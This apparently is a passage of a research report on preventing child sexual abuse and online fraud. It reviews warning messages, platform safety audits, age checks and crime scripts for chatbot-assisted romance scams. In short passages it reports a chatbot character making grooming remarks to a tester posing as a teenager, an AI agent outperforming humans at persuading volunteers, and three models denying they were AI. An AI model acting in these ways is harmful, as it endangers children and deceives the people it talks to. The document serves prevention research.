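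The figures also count sessions rather than people. Aylo identified sessions by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, so the same person counts twice if he uses a phone and a laptop, or opens a private window. Someone who searched once in a private window on each of five evenings could appear as five people, each deterred by a single warning. Some of the terms on Aylo's list were also ambiguous, and people who had not been looking for abuse material had no reason to repeat the search.

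Finally, the evaluators could not see what people did elsewhere. A person who learns that Pornhub has no such videos will stop searching there whether he has had second thoughts or is about to try another site. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge this in their chapter on limitations, although they describe a deterrent effect more confidently in their summary.

The evaluation became a journal article in *Victims & Offenders* in 2026, which repeated the 82% figure. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) summarises that article as showing that 82% of "the 2.8 million users intercepted" made no further such search in the session. The 2024 report calculated the figure from 2.18 million sessions and cautioned against treating sessions as individuals.

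#### Three Julys

In July 2023, Aylo switched the chatbot off for four weeks but left the warning running. The evaluators could then make a more useful comparison, of the same month in three different years.

| Month | What a user saw | Share of all searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.0875% |

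The share was a fifth lower with the chatbot than a year earlier, and it rose 9% once the chatbot had gone. Both changes would be expected if the chatbot helped, but these searches were becoming rarer throughout the project, which would explain some of the first change, and Aylo had reworded the warning twice in the two months before the second. The evaluators also found no difference between the rate after the chatbot returned in August 2023 and the rate in the original period with the warning alone. That is hard to explain if the chatbot helped, though the evaluators had only a few weeks of data.

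At best, the comparison of the three Julys is evidence about the chatbot. The warning and the block were in place in all three, so the comparison cannot show whether either works.

#### Help and persistence

Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, or roughly one for every 5,700 displays. The charity traced 68 calls and online chats to the project, some from frightened people who had triggered the warning once. One obstacle was that people used the chatbot most at ten in the evening, when the helpline was closed.

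At the other extreme, the evaluators identified 5,637 sessions in which the warning seemed to make no difference. These users kept searching for CSAM and little else, which fits Cornish and Clarke's description of the committed offender. Such sessions were only a quarter of one per cent of those that received a warning, but the share would be larger under a less strict definition of persistence, because nearly 400,000 sessions triggered the warning more than once.

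### Google's new wording

Since November 2013, Google has shown a notice above the results of searches related to child sexual abuse material. By the winter of 2024–25 the notice was appearing about 20 million times a month, including to people searching for news about the subject. In most countries it said that the material was illegal and explained how to report it, which is of little use to someone trying to find the material. Google staff met ten outside specialists in March 2024 to redesign the notice. The new version put the consequences of offending and the offer of confidential help first. Google introduced it in eleven regions on 12 February 2025.

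Umbach and colleagues then asked whether people who had made one such search went on to make another in the same session. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (rate after − rate before) where the notice changed − (rate after − rate before) where it did not

If repeat searching had fallen by five points in the first group of countries and by one point in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of four points. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The estimate is valid only if repeat searching would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new notice.

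The first group had about 697,000 sessions from nine countries, and the second had about 372,000 from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google filtered the results but had never shown the notice. The new wording reduced repeat searching by 3.8 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.6 to 5.0). The estimate rose to 5.6 points when the researchers used only European countries.

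Google blocked the material everywhere the whole time, so this result, unlike Steel's, reflects persuasion alone. It also reflects the difference between a new message and an old one. If the old message was already deterring people, the effect of having any warning would be larger than 3.8 points, but if it did nothing or was counterproductive, the full effect might be no more than 3.8 points.

The researchers also planned a stricter check that compared languages within the same country, which would have controlled for national events such as a police campaign or a scandal in the news. This was possible because Google had changed the notice only in certain languages in some countries. In the United States, for example, English searches got the new version but Spanish ones did not. However, the two language groups were already following different trends before February 2025, so the parallel-trends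 assumption failed and the team had to abandon the comparison. This does not refute the main result, but leaves it dependent on five comparison countries and less than four weeks of data from before the change.

The timing is also a little odd, because a notice that changes people's minds immediately should have worked from the first day. The fall became statistically detectable only about two weeks after the launch and settled at its later level after about seven. The Danish case and a police operation in Austria distorted the data for the fifth and sixth weeks, so some of this pattern may be noise.

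Umbach, who works at Google, and the other authors recommend that companies randomise such changes in future, which would remove most of these doubts.

The evidence on whether people sought help is more straightforward. Only 0.73% of sampled sessions included a click on a link to a support service, but that was about 5,000 sessions. In Britain, where the old notice already had a link to Stop It Now, the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. The helplines' own records also show an increase, and they are valuable because Google did not produce them. Stop It Now in Britain gained about 33 website visitors a day from the notice, and its Australian counterpart gained six.

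### Nine messages on the dark web

A threat to trace someone's connection means little on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. In 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested warnings on Ahmia, a Tor search engine that filters CSAM sites out of its index and blocks any search containing one of 1,281 banned terms. Users who make a blocked search see a page about ReDirection, an anonymous self-help programme for people who want to stop viewing such images.

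For 70 days that autumn the researchers rotated nine versions of the page. One was neutral and merely described the programme. The other eight covered four themes, each in a positive and a negative version:

- the law and the personal cost of an arrest
- the harm to children
- the reader's ability to take control and get help
- the shame and anxiety that searching may cause

Each version ran for a day at a time, except on every tenth day, when the site showed a randomly chosen version for each blocked search. Those seven days are the strongest part of the study, because news or the day of the week could not have favoured one message over another.

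Ahmia handled 19.6 million searches during the campaign and the 70 days before it, and more than 3.1 million of them triggered a warning. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it. On the random days, all eight themed messages led to clicks more often than the neutral one. The most successful message said that the images harm children and that searching for them adds to the harm. About one in five of these warnings led to a click, compared with one in eight for the neutral message, a 76% increase in the odds.

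The wording explains only part of the rise, because the researchers had also tidied the page and moved the link to the top. On the random days, people clicked the link in 12.17% of warnings that carried the neutral message, so the new layout may account for about half of the overall improvement. This is useful because a company can move a link more easily than it can find the best wording.

The new messages had no detectable effect on searching. The share of searches that triggered a warning did not change when the campaign began, and it did not depend on which message was running. However, the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall of a quarter in the odds that a search would trigger the warning, or a rise of about an eighth. Ahmia also keeps no record of individual users, so the researchers could not tell whether people who clicked for help then searched again.

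Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that there was little room for a further fall, because CSAM searches on Ahmia had already dropped by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024 while total searches doubled. They attribute the drop to the site's earlier blocking and warnings. They may be right, but they did not compare Ahmia with another site, and people who learn that it returns nothing have good reason to stop using it for this purpose. Nearly one search in six still matched the banned list, which also makes it hard to believe that there was no room for a further fall.

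### Which wording, and for how long

The best wording seems to depend on what the company wants the reader to do. In the honeypot trials, which measured whether visitors left, messages about the law, arrest and tracing worked best, while messages about harm had smaller effects that Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe as statistically unreliable. On Ahmia, where success meant clicking for help, the harm messages worked best and the legal ones ranked in the middle. Therapeutic wording turned away many visitors in the 2024 honeypot trial, though slightly fewer than the deterrent message.

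People's opinions of warning messages are a poor guide to which ones lead to help-seeking. In an earlier study by Ó Ciardha and other colleagues, volunteers ranked messages about distress and self-control as the most likely to make someone seek help. On Ahmia, distress was the weakest of the four message themes.

These comparisons involve different people as well as different aims. GetFit's visitors were mostly young men browsing a fitness site, whereas Ahmia's users had installed special software and had little reason to fear being traced. The differences between themes on Ahmia were also modest, and positive and negative versions performed similarly. A company that has to choose without testing would do reasonably well with a short notice that states the law and the harm and includes a visible link to help. Google's new notice roughly follows this pattern.

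Warnings may lose their effect through habituation, as people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. The wording on Pornhub stayed the same until May 2023, and Scanlan and colleagues found that the project's impact diminished, especially after the first three months. Requests for information about the helpline fell faster than the number of warnings did. The evaluators suspect that the same people were repeatedly seeing the same notice, and suggest changing its text and appearance from time to time.

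Ahmia's rotating messages showed no such decline, but the campaign lasted only 70 days, so it ended before Pornhub's results had worsened most. Google's researchers followed the new notice for 14 weeks, only four weeks longer. These studies therefore didn't test whether changing the messages regularly prevents habituation over a year or more. Blocking doesn't have this weakness, because a blocked search returns no results however often someone repeats it.

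### Blocking, persuasion and the outcomes

| Study | What changed | Was the material blocked? | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prichard and colleagues, 2021, and the two later trials | A warning or none | There was no real site to block | Attempts to enter a fake pornography site |
| Steel | Removal, filtering and warnings together | From 2013 | Searches on Google |
| Scanlan and colleagues | A chatbot on or off | Throughout | Searches and visits to a helpline |
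| Umbach and colleagues | New wording for old | Throughout | Repeat searches and clicks for help |
| Ó Ciardha and colleagues | Nine wordings and a new layout | Throughout | Searches and clicks for help |

The largest fall in real searching followed the only change that introduced blocking. Google and Ahmia already had blocks in place and changed only their messages. Repeat searching then fell by a few points on Google, and overall searching on Ahmia did not measurably change. Blocking therefore probably reduces searching more than warnings do. The comparison is rough because Steel counted all searches over a year, while Umbach counted second searches within a session, after Google had been showing a warning for more than eleven years. A company could settle the question by blocking the material for everyone and showing the warning to a random half of users, but none of these companies did.

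The outcomes in the table are all early steps between curiosity and harm: searches, clicks and attempts to enter a site. The researchers did not measure whether fewer children suffered abuse or whether anyone obtained less CSAM, which would require knowing whether blocked users found it elsewhere. The small number of clicks for help may matter more than it suggests if people go on to complete a programme, but the researchers did not track people after they clicked.

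The same few people did much of this research, as elsewhere in situational crime prevention. Scanlan and Wortley co-authored the Pornhub evaluation, the Google study and honeypot trials, and Steel and Ó Ciardha also worked on the Google study. The researchers are frank about limitations, but the main results would be more secure if a team with no stake in warnings replicated them.

In June 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) recommended making deterrence messages compulsory across platforms. This seems reasonable as an addition to blocking, because a notice costs little and directs some people to help. A notice above working links would be a much weaker safeguard, because even in the best of the honeypot results, about a third of the people who read a warning still tried to enter the site.

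## Do limits on contact, images and age protect children on online platforms?

Warning messages address people who search for abuse material. Other offenders approach children directly. An adult who wants a sexual picture from a 13-year-old stranger has to find her, get a message to her and persuade her to send the picture. Social media, game and phone companies can limit each of these steps, and most of the limits work whether or not anyone reads a warning.

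Researchers have tested many of these limits on social media and found that more than half fail. Nobody yet knows how much abuse the ones that work prevent, because none of the tests and evaluations described below measured how often adults groomed or extorted children.

### From first contact to threat

Grooming means winning a child's trust to sexually abuse them. In sexual extortion, the offender threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim sends more images, pays or meets some other demand. According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), groomers commonly make contact in a public online space and then move to encrypted messaging, where the company cannot read what they write. Children told the charity Thorn much the same for its *2022 Online Grooming Report*. For extortion, the offender also needs someone to threaten to send the image to. Snap, the company that runs Snapchat,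 found in a survey of young people that nearly a third of extortion cases involved a threat to send the images to family and friends, and that offenders demanded contact lists from a quarter of victims.

| Limit | How it works | What it should interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Private account by default | Only followers whom the child approves can see posts and friends | Finding a child, and learning whom to threaten her with |
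| Limits on recommendations | The platform does not suggest children and unknown adults to each other | Finding a child |
| Message block | An adult cannot write to a child who does not follow him | First contact |
| Age assurance before chat | Players must show their age before they can talk, and may then talk only to people of a similar age | First contact |
| Nudity detection on the device | Software on the phone recognises a nude image and blurs or blocks it | Getting the image |

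Most of these limits separate adults from children, so they don't stop offenders who are children themselves, such as classmates. In a survey published by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, at least a quarter of teenage victims of online sexual violence reported an adult offender. The true share may be higher, since victims can't always tell how old someone is. Leger's *Online Sexual Abuse Among Canadian Teens* also reports that 86% of the victims were harmed in private messages or closed chats. That is a good reason to prevent the first contact, because outsiders can do little once the conversation is private.

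### Tests of teen accounts

Companies tend to report how many people a safeguard covers. In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, which are private by default and have strict message settings, and enrolled teenagers automatically. A year later it was extending them to hundreds of millions of young people on Facebook and Messenger, according to Overturned's *Instagram's Teen Accounts are Sugar Pills for Parents, not Safety for Kids*. That figure is useful only to someone who also knows whether the safeguards work. Because Meta enrolled everyone, there was also no group of unprotected teenagers for comparison.

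Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) was the first detailed test of these limits. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta executive, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy set up accounts posing as teenagers, parents and strangers, and tried 47 of the safety features that Meta had announced. A feature failed if it no longer existed or if a tester could get round it in less than three minutes. Thirty failed, nine gave some protection and eight worked as described. Of the 24 features meant to prevent unwanted contact and bullying, 13 failed and only five fully worked.

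Meta's block on messages from adults shows why such tests are needed. Meta announced in 2021 that adults could no longer message under-18s who did not follow them, but in March 2025 the testers' adult account could still do so. When they tried again in June and July, Meta had fixed the fault.

But adults could still get around the repaired block, because Instagram kept recommending adult strangers, some in other countries, for the teenage accounts to follow. Once a teenager followed one of these adults, the adult could message the teenager. Instagram warned teenagers about some follow requests from unknown adults, but not about the adults it recommended. The app also encouraged new teenage users to turn on disappearing messages, which nobody can report once they disappear.

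Fairplay suggests that tens or even hundreds of thousands of inappropriate conversations may have occurred while the block was broken. This is a guess based on Instagram's size, and according to the report, the testers did not measure how often teenagers came to harm. The report also describes public accounts as considerably more likely to attract unwanted sexual advances. That is plausible, but teenagers who make their accounts public often want more followers and may be readier to talk to strangers, so the difference doesn't show how many advances a private default prevents.

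Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University then tested 86 features on four platforms between December 2025 and June 2026. They asked whether each feature worked as the company claimed and whether a child could realistically use it. Only 35 passed, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Snapchat failed on 8 of 11 features and Instagram on 20 of 29, while YouTube and TikTok failed on about half. (These platform figures add up to 50 failures, one fewer than the total of 51 that the university gives.)

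Researchers found that an adult Snapchat account could find a teenager by typing in her username and then send her a friend request. The app also recommended unknown people to teenage accounts. The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026) describes how The New York Times reproduced both results almost a month after the researchers had told Snap. The researchers' summary in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* goes further and describes adults messaging teenagers "with no restrictions". A friend request is less serious than unrestricted messaging because the teenager can ignore it. Snap replied that the researchers were deliberately trying to bypass its safeguards and did not behave like typical users. That is a weak answer because searching for a username is ordinary on Snapchat, and offenders are not typical users either.

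Both projects had ties to campaigners. Fairplay lobbies for regulation, and the Heat Initiative, a child-safety nonprofit, supported the later audit, as i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* notes. TikTok says its internal review found its features working as intended. The findings on individual features are still fairly reliable, because the 2025 testers kept screen recordings and journalists could repeat many of the 2026 tests. The overall percentages are much less informative because they give a broken reminder to take a break the same weight as a broken message block. They also can't be compared between years, because the researchers changed both the list of features and the standard for passing.

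The safeguards that worked may be more useful to a designer than those that failed. Instagram made new teenage accounts private. TikTok's version for under-13s only lets children watch, with no comments or messages, and that restriction worked too. Laura Edelson, who led the research at Northeastern, concluded that it works well to make the safest setting the default and to remove a risky feature for the youngest users instead of trying to make it safer. But every safeguard meant to stop users from mistreating one another failed on all four platforms, and many banned-word filters missed a simple misspelling.

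### Nudity detection on the device

Nudity detection acts later, when the child is about to take, send or open a sexual image. The software runs on the phone, so it can examine a picture before an app encrypts it. It also works regardless of who is at the other end. The IWF describes a 16-year-old girl who sent nude pictures to someone she thought was her own age. He then told her he was 32 and threatened to share them. If he had registered as a teenager, a block on messages from adults would not have stopped him, but software that blocked the pictures from being sent might have.

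Meta, Apple and Google have all built nudity detection into some of their messaging services, but none has added it to all of its encrypted services, so an offender can ask a child to switch to an app without it. The IWF therefore wants phones used by children to block the creation, sharing and viewing of nude images in every app. It also points out that a platform's rules for under-18s have no effect on accounts that belong to adults, or on children's accounts that the platform mistakes for adults' accounts.

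Such software has large potential because it might prevent "self-generated" images, an unsatisfactory term for pictures that children take of themselves, often under pressure or deception. In 2025, 85% of the reports in which the IWF confirmed abuse material included at least one such image. But the IWF offers no figures on whether existing tools have reduced the number of these images. It bases its case on the existence of the technology and the judgement of child-protection organisations. Much would also depend on whether the child can override the software, because a child who is being threatened will probably press a "send anyway" button.

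### Australia's minimum age

A minimum age should interrupt grooming at the start, because nobody can follow or message a child who has no account. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. In January 2026, the regulator, eSafety, announced that companies had already removed access to 4.7 million accounts (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, 2026). This figure too counts how widely a limit was applied, and a child may have several accounts or open a new one.

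The official evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), is more informative. It surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the law and again about three months after it began. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, or by about a fifth. The study has no comparison group, but children tend to join social media as they grow up, and these children were a few months older by the second survey, so the law may have reduced account ownership slightly more than the raw fall suggests.

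The share who used these platforms at all fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children can watch many videos without logging in, and some use a parent's or sibling's account. This difference matters for preventing grooming because a stranger cannot message a child who watches YouTube without an account, whereas a child on a parent's account may have no protections for teenagers.

Two university studies also found that most teenagers had stayed on restricted platforms. One followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and more than 85% of those under 16 were still using the platforms three months into the law, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover, so the law may have had a small effect. The other study surveyed 136 teenagers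 aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created one, so at least 26 had done both. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. Because the sample was small and the study compared two separate groups, the researchers could easily have missed a modest change.

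Platforms' failure to check ages seems to be the main reason for these results. Among children who still had an account, 50.2% told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said it had misjudged their age, and 37.1% had listed an age of 16 or above. More elaborate ways of avoiding the checks were less common, perhaps because few children needed them.

On harm, the three-month survey covered only problems such as compulsive use and left contact with offenders for a later round. The closest available figure is the number of complaints, and AAP, the Australian news agency, reported that by March there had been no discernible drop in under-16s' reports of cyberbullying and image-based abuse. Complaints are a poor measure of abuse because they also depend on how many victims know where to go, and publicity about the law may have increased that number. In any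 case, as with Britain's early steering locks, the minimum age can't be expected to produce a large fall when most account holders have not yet been affected by it.

Early on, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which could make children less safe. In routine activity theory, a parent who knows what a child is doing online is a capable guardian, and a child using a forbidden account has a reason to hide it from that parent. Children also began to use messaging apps and online games more often, both of which the law exempts. The Australian government is reviewing Roblox, one of the exempt games platforms, over concerns about grooming, according to Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*.

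A game could address that risk more directly by checking ages before letting anyone chat. But neither the Australian evaluations nor the two audits tested such a check, so they don't show whether it keeps adults away from children.

### Errors near the threshold

Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, from a typed date of birth to an identity document. Many platforms estimate age from a photograph of the user's face. The estimate may be off by a year or two, which hardly matters for a 9-year-old or a 40-year-old but matters a great deal for a 15-year-old.

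If a system's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, about two thirds of its estimates fall within two years of the true age. The table shows how often such a system would treat people as old enough if it required an estimated age of 16, or a more cautious 18. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular product.

| True age | Passes when the estimate must be at least 16 | Passes when the estimate must be at least 18 |
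|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 16% | 2% |
| 15 | 31% | 7% |
| 17 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% |

The stricter setting keeps out most 15-year-olds, but it also turns away more than two thirds of 17-year-olds, who are entitled to an account. No setting removes both errors. A company can offer the 17-year-olds a second check, such as an identity document, but this gives them somewhat less privacy and disadvantages those who have no document. The 18.2% in the Australian survey is a share of the children who kept their accounts, so it can't be read as this kind of error rate, which would be a share of the children whom the platforms checked.

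Age checks are easier to pass when children can retry them. EducationHQ reports that eSafety found some platforms letting under-16s repeat the same check until they passed. If a child has a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The real chance would be lower because each attempt uses the same face, though a child can vary the attempts by changing the lighting or frowning. A company can limit retries at almost no cost.

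If a platform misclassifies a child as an adult, she loses every protection that depends on age. Her account may be public, strangers can message her, and the app may recommend her to them. The opposite error lets an adult into a space where other users expect to meet only children. This is likely to be rarer, because few adults want to be there, but the most dangerous adults are among those who try hardest to get in.

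A single cautious threshold makes this second problem worse. In the illustration, raising the required estimate from 16 to 18 increases the share of 20-year-olds classed with the children from 2% to 16%. A safer design would put people whose age is uncertain in a middle group, with access to neither adult features nor children's chat until a better check confirmed their age. Even this fails if users can simply type in their age, as the IWF's case of the 32-year-old shows.

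### Defaults and missing features in AI products

Defaults are the easiest of these measures to copy, but they work best for users who have little reason to change them. A private account protects a teenager like this, and on Instagram an under-16 needs a parent's permission to change the setting. On a site for user-made characters, an offender can undo a private default with one click. A developer can therefore rely on defaults to protect a child who uses a chatbot, for instance by keeping her conversations and any character she makes private. But to stop an adult from making a character out of a real child, the developer needs a limit that the adult cannot switch off.

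Removing features goes further, and TikTok's version for under-13s suggests that this can be done reliably. An equivalent chatbot for young users would have no sexual role play, no image editing and no characters written by strangers. The ban on strangers' characters would replace the block on messages from adults, which would be useless on a companion site because an adult can write a character that talks to children. The IWF describes a test on Character.AI in which a character with "paedophilic and abusive tendencies" told a tester posing as a 15-year-old girl that she was mature for her age and asked about her virginity. The IWF wants age limits on sexual content in chatbots, but a chatbot that predicts its users' ages will make the same errors near the threshold as a social media platform.

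Protection should also work without the child having to do anything. Fairplay cites Meta's own estimates that fewer than 1% of people who have a harmful experience on Instagram report it, and that only 2% of those who report get help. Thorn found that nearly a quarter of children had stayed in contact with someone online who made them uncomfortable. A "report this character" button is worth having, but a developer who relies on it will learn of very little of the abuse.

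Instagram's recommendations are the example AI developers have most reason to study, because they undid a message block that was working. Chatbots now combine a model with search, memory, image tools and shared characters, often built by different teams. Testing each part separately would miss this kind of failure. A model that refuses to reveal where a child goes to school does not protect her if its search tool displays the answer beside the refusal.

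## How can a designer find the points where an abuse can be interrupted?

A designer can look for places to interrupt an abuse by writing what criminologists call a crime script, a step-by-step account of how offenders carry out a particular crime. Instagram's block on messages from adults, for example, could not protect teenagers while the app kept recommending adult strangers to them. If Meta's designers had written out every step between an adult opening an account and a child reading his message, they would have had a good chance of spotting the problem before release.

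### Crime scripts

In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish borrowed the idea of a "script" from cognitive scientists, who used the word for what people know about routine events. In a restaurant, for example, customers wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave without having to plan any of it. Cornish suggested that practised offenders commit crimes in much the same way. In simplified form, his general script starts with preparation and then the approach, in which the offender enters the setting and gets into position. The act, its completion and the aftermath follow.

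The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understand the crime from beginning to end* breaks joyriding into steps. The thief gets a screwdriver or duplicate keys, enters a car park, hangs around without attracting attention and rejects any car with an alarm. He breaks in, forces the ignition and drives out. After the ride he abandons the car or sets fire to it. An immobiliser affects only one of these steps. Shops could also control the sale of duplicate keys, attendants could watch the exits, and police could monitor the places where joyriders dump cars.

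Measures at several steps can together stop more offenders than a single measure. If each of three independent measures stopped 30% of the offenders who reached it, 34% (0.7³) would get past all three. The real figure would probably be higher, because people who get past one measure tend to be more determined, as the researchers found with the warnings on the fake Swap My Babe site.

Cornish warns against writing scripts for broad categories such as robbery or car theft. A joyrider and a thief who exports cars may break into the same vehicle, but only the exporter needs false papers and a buyer, so a check at the docks would affect only him.

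Ekblom and Gill (2015) object in *Rewriting the Script* that the psychological idea behind crime scripts was unclear, and too narrow for the research that now relies on it. This objection matters less to a designer than to someone who wants to explain how offenders think, because a designer can use a list of steps whether or not any offender has it in mind.

### Building a script from cases

Dehghanniri and Borrion found no publication that described the whole process of making a script. Cornish advises starting from one real case, writing down everything the offender did in order, and then adding similar cases one at a time.

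A chatbot company can draw on several kinds of evidence, each with different gaps. Police and court files usually contain dates, accounts and payments, but investigators collect what helps them identify and convict someone, so they may have recorded little about how the offender prepared. User reports arrive sooner and can show which feature caused the trouble, though few people make them. Victims can often supply all the messages and explain why a particular one persuaded them, but they seldom know what the offender did before contacting them or whether software wrote the offender's messages.

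The team sorts these facts under the steps of the general script and looks for steps with nothing under them. It also notes the alternatives at each step. For example, a fraudster may collect money by bank transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency, and if a measure blocks one of these, he may switch to another.

Cornish recommends asking offenders about attempts that failed or that they abandoned, because these show where the crime is already difficult. A chatbot company may find this information more easily in its own records, which can show which requests the model refused and what the user typed next.

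Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025), in *Love as Bait*, built a script for online romance scams from 50 published studies. It has nine scenes:

1. preparing a false identity
2. choosing a target
3. making contact
4. moving to a private channel
5. grooming
6. asking for money
7. collecting it
8. squeezing the victim with threats once the payments stop
9. the aftermath, in which the same victim may be approached again

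When a victim resists a request for money, the scammer often returns to the earlier affection and reassurance, so a warning that makes her hesitate once may not be enough.

A weakness of the script is that few of the 50 studies behind it drew directly on offenders. Ten of the studies contained earlier models of the scam, and none of those models did. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan acknowledge that researchers still need to check the script against court records or offenders' own accounts.

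### A romance fraud with a chatbot's help

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were survivors whom criminal syndicates had trafficked and forced to work. The workers befriended strangers online over weeks or months, and senior staff then steered the victims towards fake cryptocurrency investments. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so this finding may not hold for scammers in general.

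The table divides such a fraud into five steps. The changes in the third column are possibilities for a designer to consider.

| Step | What AI adds, and the feature that supplies it | What change could interrupt it | What lies outside the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a persona | A consistent life story and matching pictures, from text and image generation | Refuse to make identity documents or to put a real person's face on an invented profile | Stolen photographs and purchased accounts |
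| Finding targets | A different greeting for each stranger and quick background research, from text generation and web search | Limit bulk personal messages and searches for private individuals | Dating sites, and lists of past victims that scammers sell one another |
| Sustaining many conversations | Fluent replies in many languages that recall what each victim said, from translation, memory and automated access | Look for patterns across whole conversations and accounts | Encrypted apps, and workers who copy and paste |
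| Asking for money | A believable emergency or investment pitch, from reply drafting | Refuse requests that combine a false identity with an appeal for money | Senior scammers who take over the conversation |
| Moving the money | Fairly little, perhaps help with a fake trading site, from coding tools | Refuse to build sites that display invented balances | Banks, gift card sellers and cryptocurrency exchanges |

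The third step has the most work that AI could take over. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust. Gressel and colleagues had not heard of any syndicate that had fully automated this work. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. This may change as model prices fall.

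To test whether software could do this work, the researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, one of whom was secretly an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% (about ten people) installed it for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

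This is good evidence that a language model can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but weak evidence that AI is better at fraud than professional scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, and the two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may not have been equally appealing. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

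Scammers use AI mostly in the parts of a romance scam that show the least sign of a crime. A message asking how someone's day went is harmless on its own, and commercial filters that checked messages one at a time missed the scams altogether. The clearest sign is the request for money, but by then a senior scammer has taken over, usually in an encrypted app, so the chatbot company may never see that part of the conversation.

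Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows a conversation over time and looks for a sequence such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) provides a dataset for training models to recognise scams, which is a step towards such software. Each entry contains part of a conversation, a label stating whether it is a scam, the scammer's likely next line and an explanation of his aim. One entry begins with a caller who claims to be from the prosecutors' office in Seoul.

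Such a model would suit a phone company or messaging app better than a chatbot, because it needs access to the exchange with the victim. A scammer who opens a new chat for each translation gives the chatbot only fragments of that exchange. The chatbot's provider could link the chats across his account, but together they might look much like those of a professional translator or someone in a long-distance relationship.

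The last step is mostly for other companies to interrupt. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that a ready-made copy of an investment site costs a little over $200, so a chatbot's refusal to build one would achieve little. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan suggest that shops show warnings when people buy gift cards and that banks look for unusual transfers. In the Netherlands, the 264 romance-scam victims with registered financial losses in 2023 lost an average of nearly €29,000 each, so even a late interruption could save a victim a lot of money.

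### Mapping the techniques onto a chatbot

Designers can use a script to find where to intervene and the 25 techniques for ideas about how to do it. The next table uses the five groups from Cornish and Clarke (2003) and covers other abuses as well as fraud. "Tested" means that researchers have measured how products or people responded, though the results may have been poor. The proposals are based on reasoning, even where companies already do something similar.

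| Group | Measure | Status | Likely way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Train the model to refuse requests for abusive messages | Tested on chatbots | The user asks for a harmless-looking part of the task, such as a translation |
| Increase the effort | Limit how many people one account can write to through automated access | Proposal | The user spreads the work over many accounts |
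| Increase the risks | Scan each message for signs of fraud and review the accounts behind them | Scanning tested on invented conversations | Friendly messages contain no such signs |
| Increase the risks | Scan whole conversations for the pattern of a known script | Proposal | The user starts a new chat for every reply |
| Reduce the rewards | Make the model admit to being AI when someone asks, whatever its instructions | Existing safeguards tested on three models, which all denied it | A scammer reads the reply first and deletes the admission |
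| Reduce the rewards | Remove payment details and investment links from automated messages | Proposal | The scammer sends them himself |
| Reduce provocations | Switch off suggested follow-up questions when the subject is violence | Proposal | The user thinks of the next question |
| Reduce provocations | Train the model not to endorse a grudge against a particular person | Proposal | The model also doubts people who are describing real abuse |
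| Remove excuses | Show a short warning when a prohibited request begins | Tested on search engines and websites | Determined users click past it, and others stop noticing it |
| Remove excuses | Ask whether a real person has consented before imitating them | Proposal | The user lies |

Researchers have tested only the warnings on people tempted to do something wrong. In the other tests, they examined the software's output. A refusal in those tests shows that the model withheld help on that occasion, but it doesn't show whether an abuser would have gone after a victim by other means, because the testers had no victim.

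Measures against provocation have the least evidence behind them, although some are easy to implement. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* describes continuous suggestions for harmful follow-up prompts as a design feature that European rules could restrict. Removing these suggestions would have little effect on a user with a settled plan, but it might matter more for a teenager who would have stopped after one angry question if the chatbot had not suggested others.

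### Earlier attempts to apply the theory

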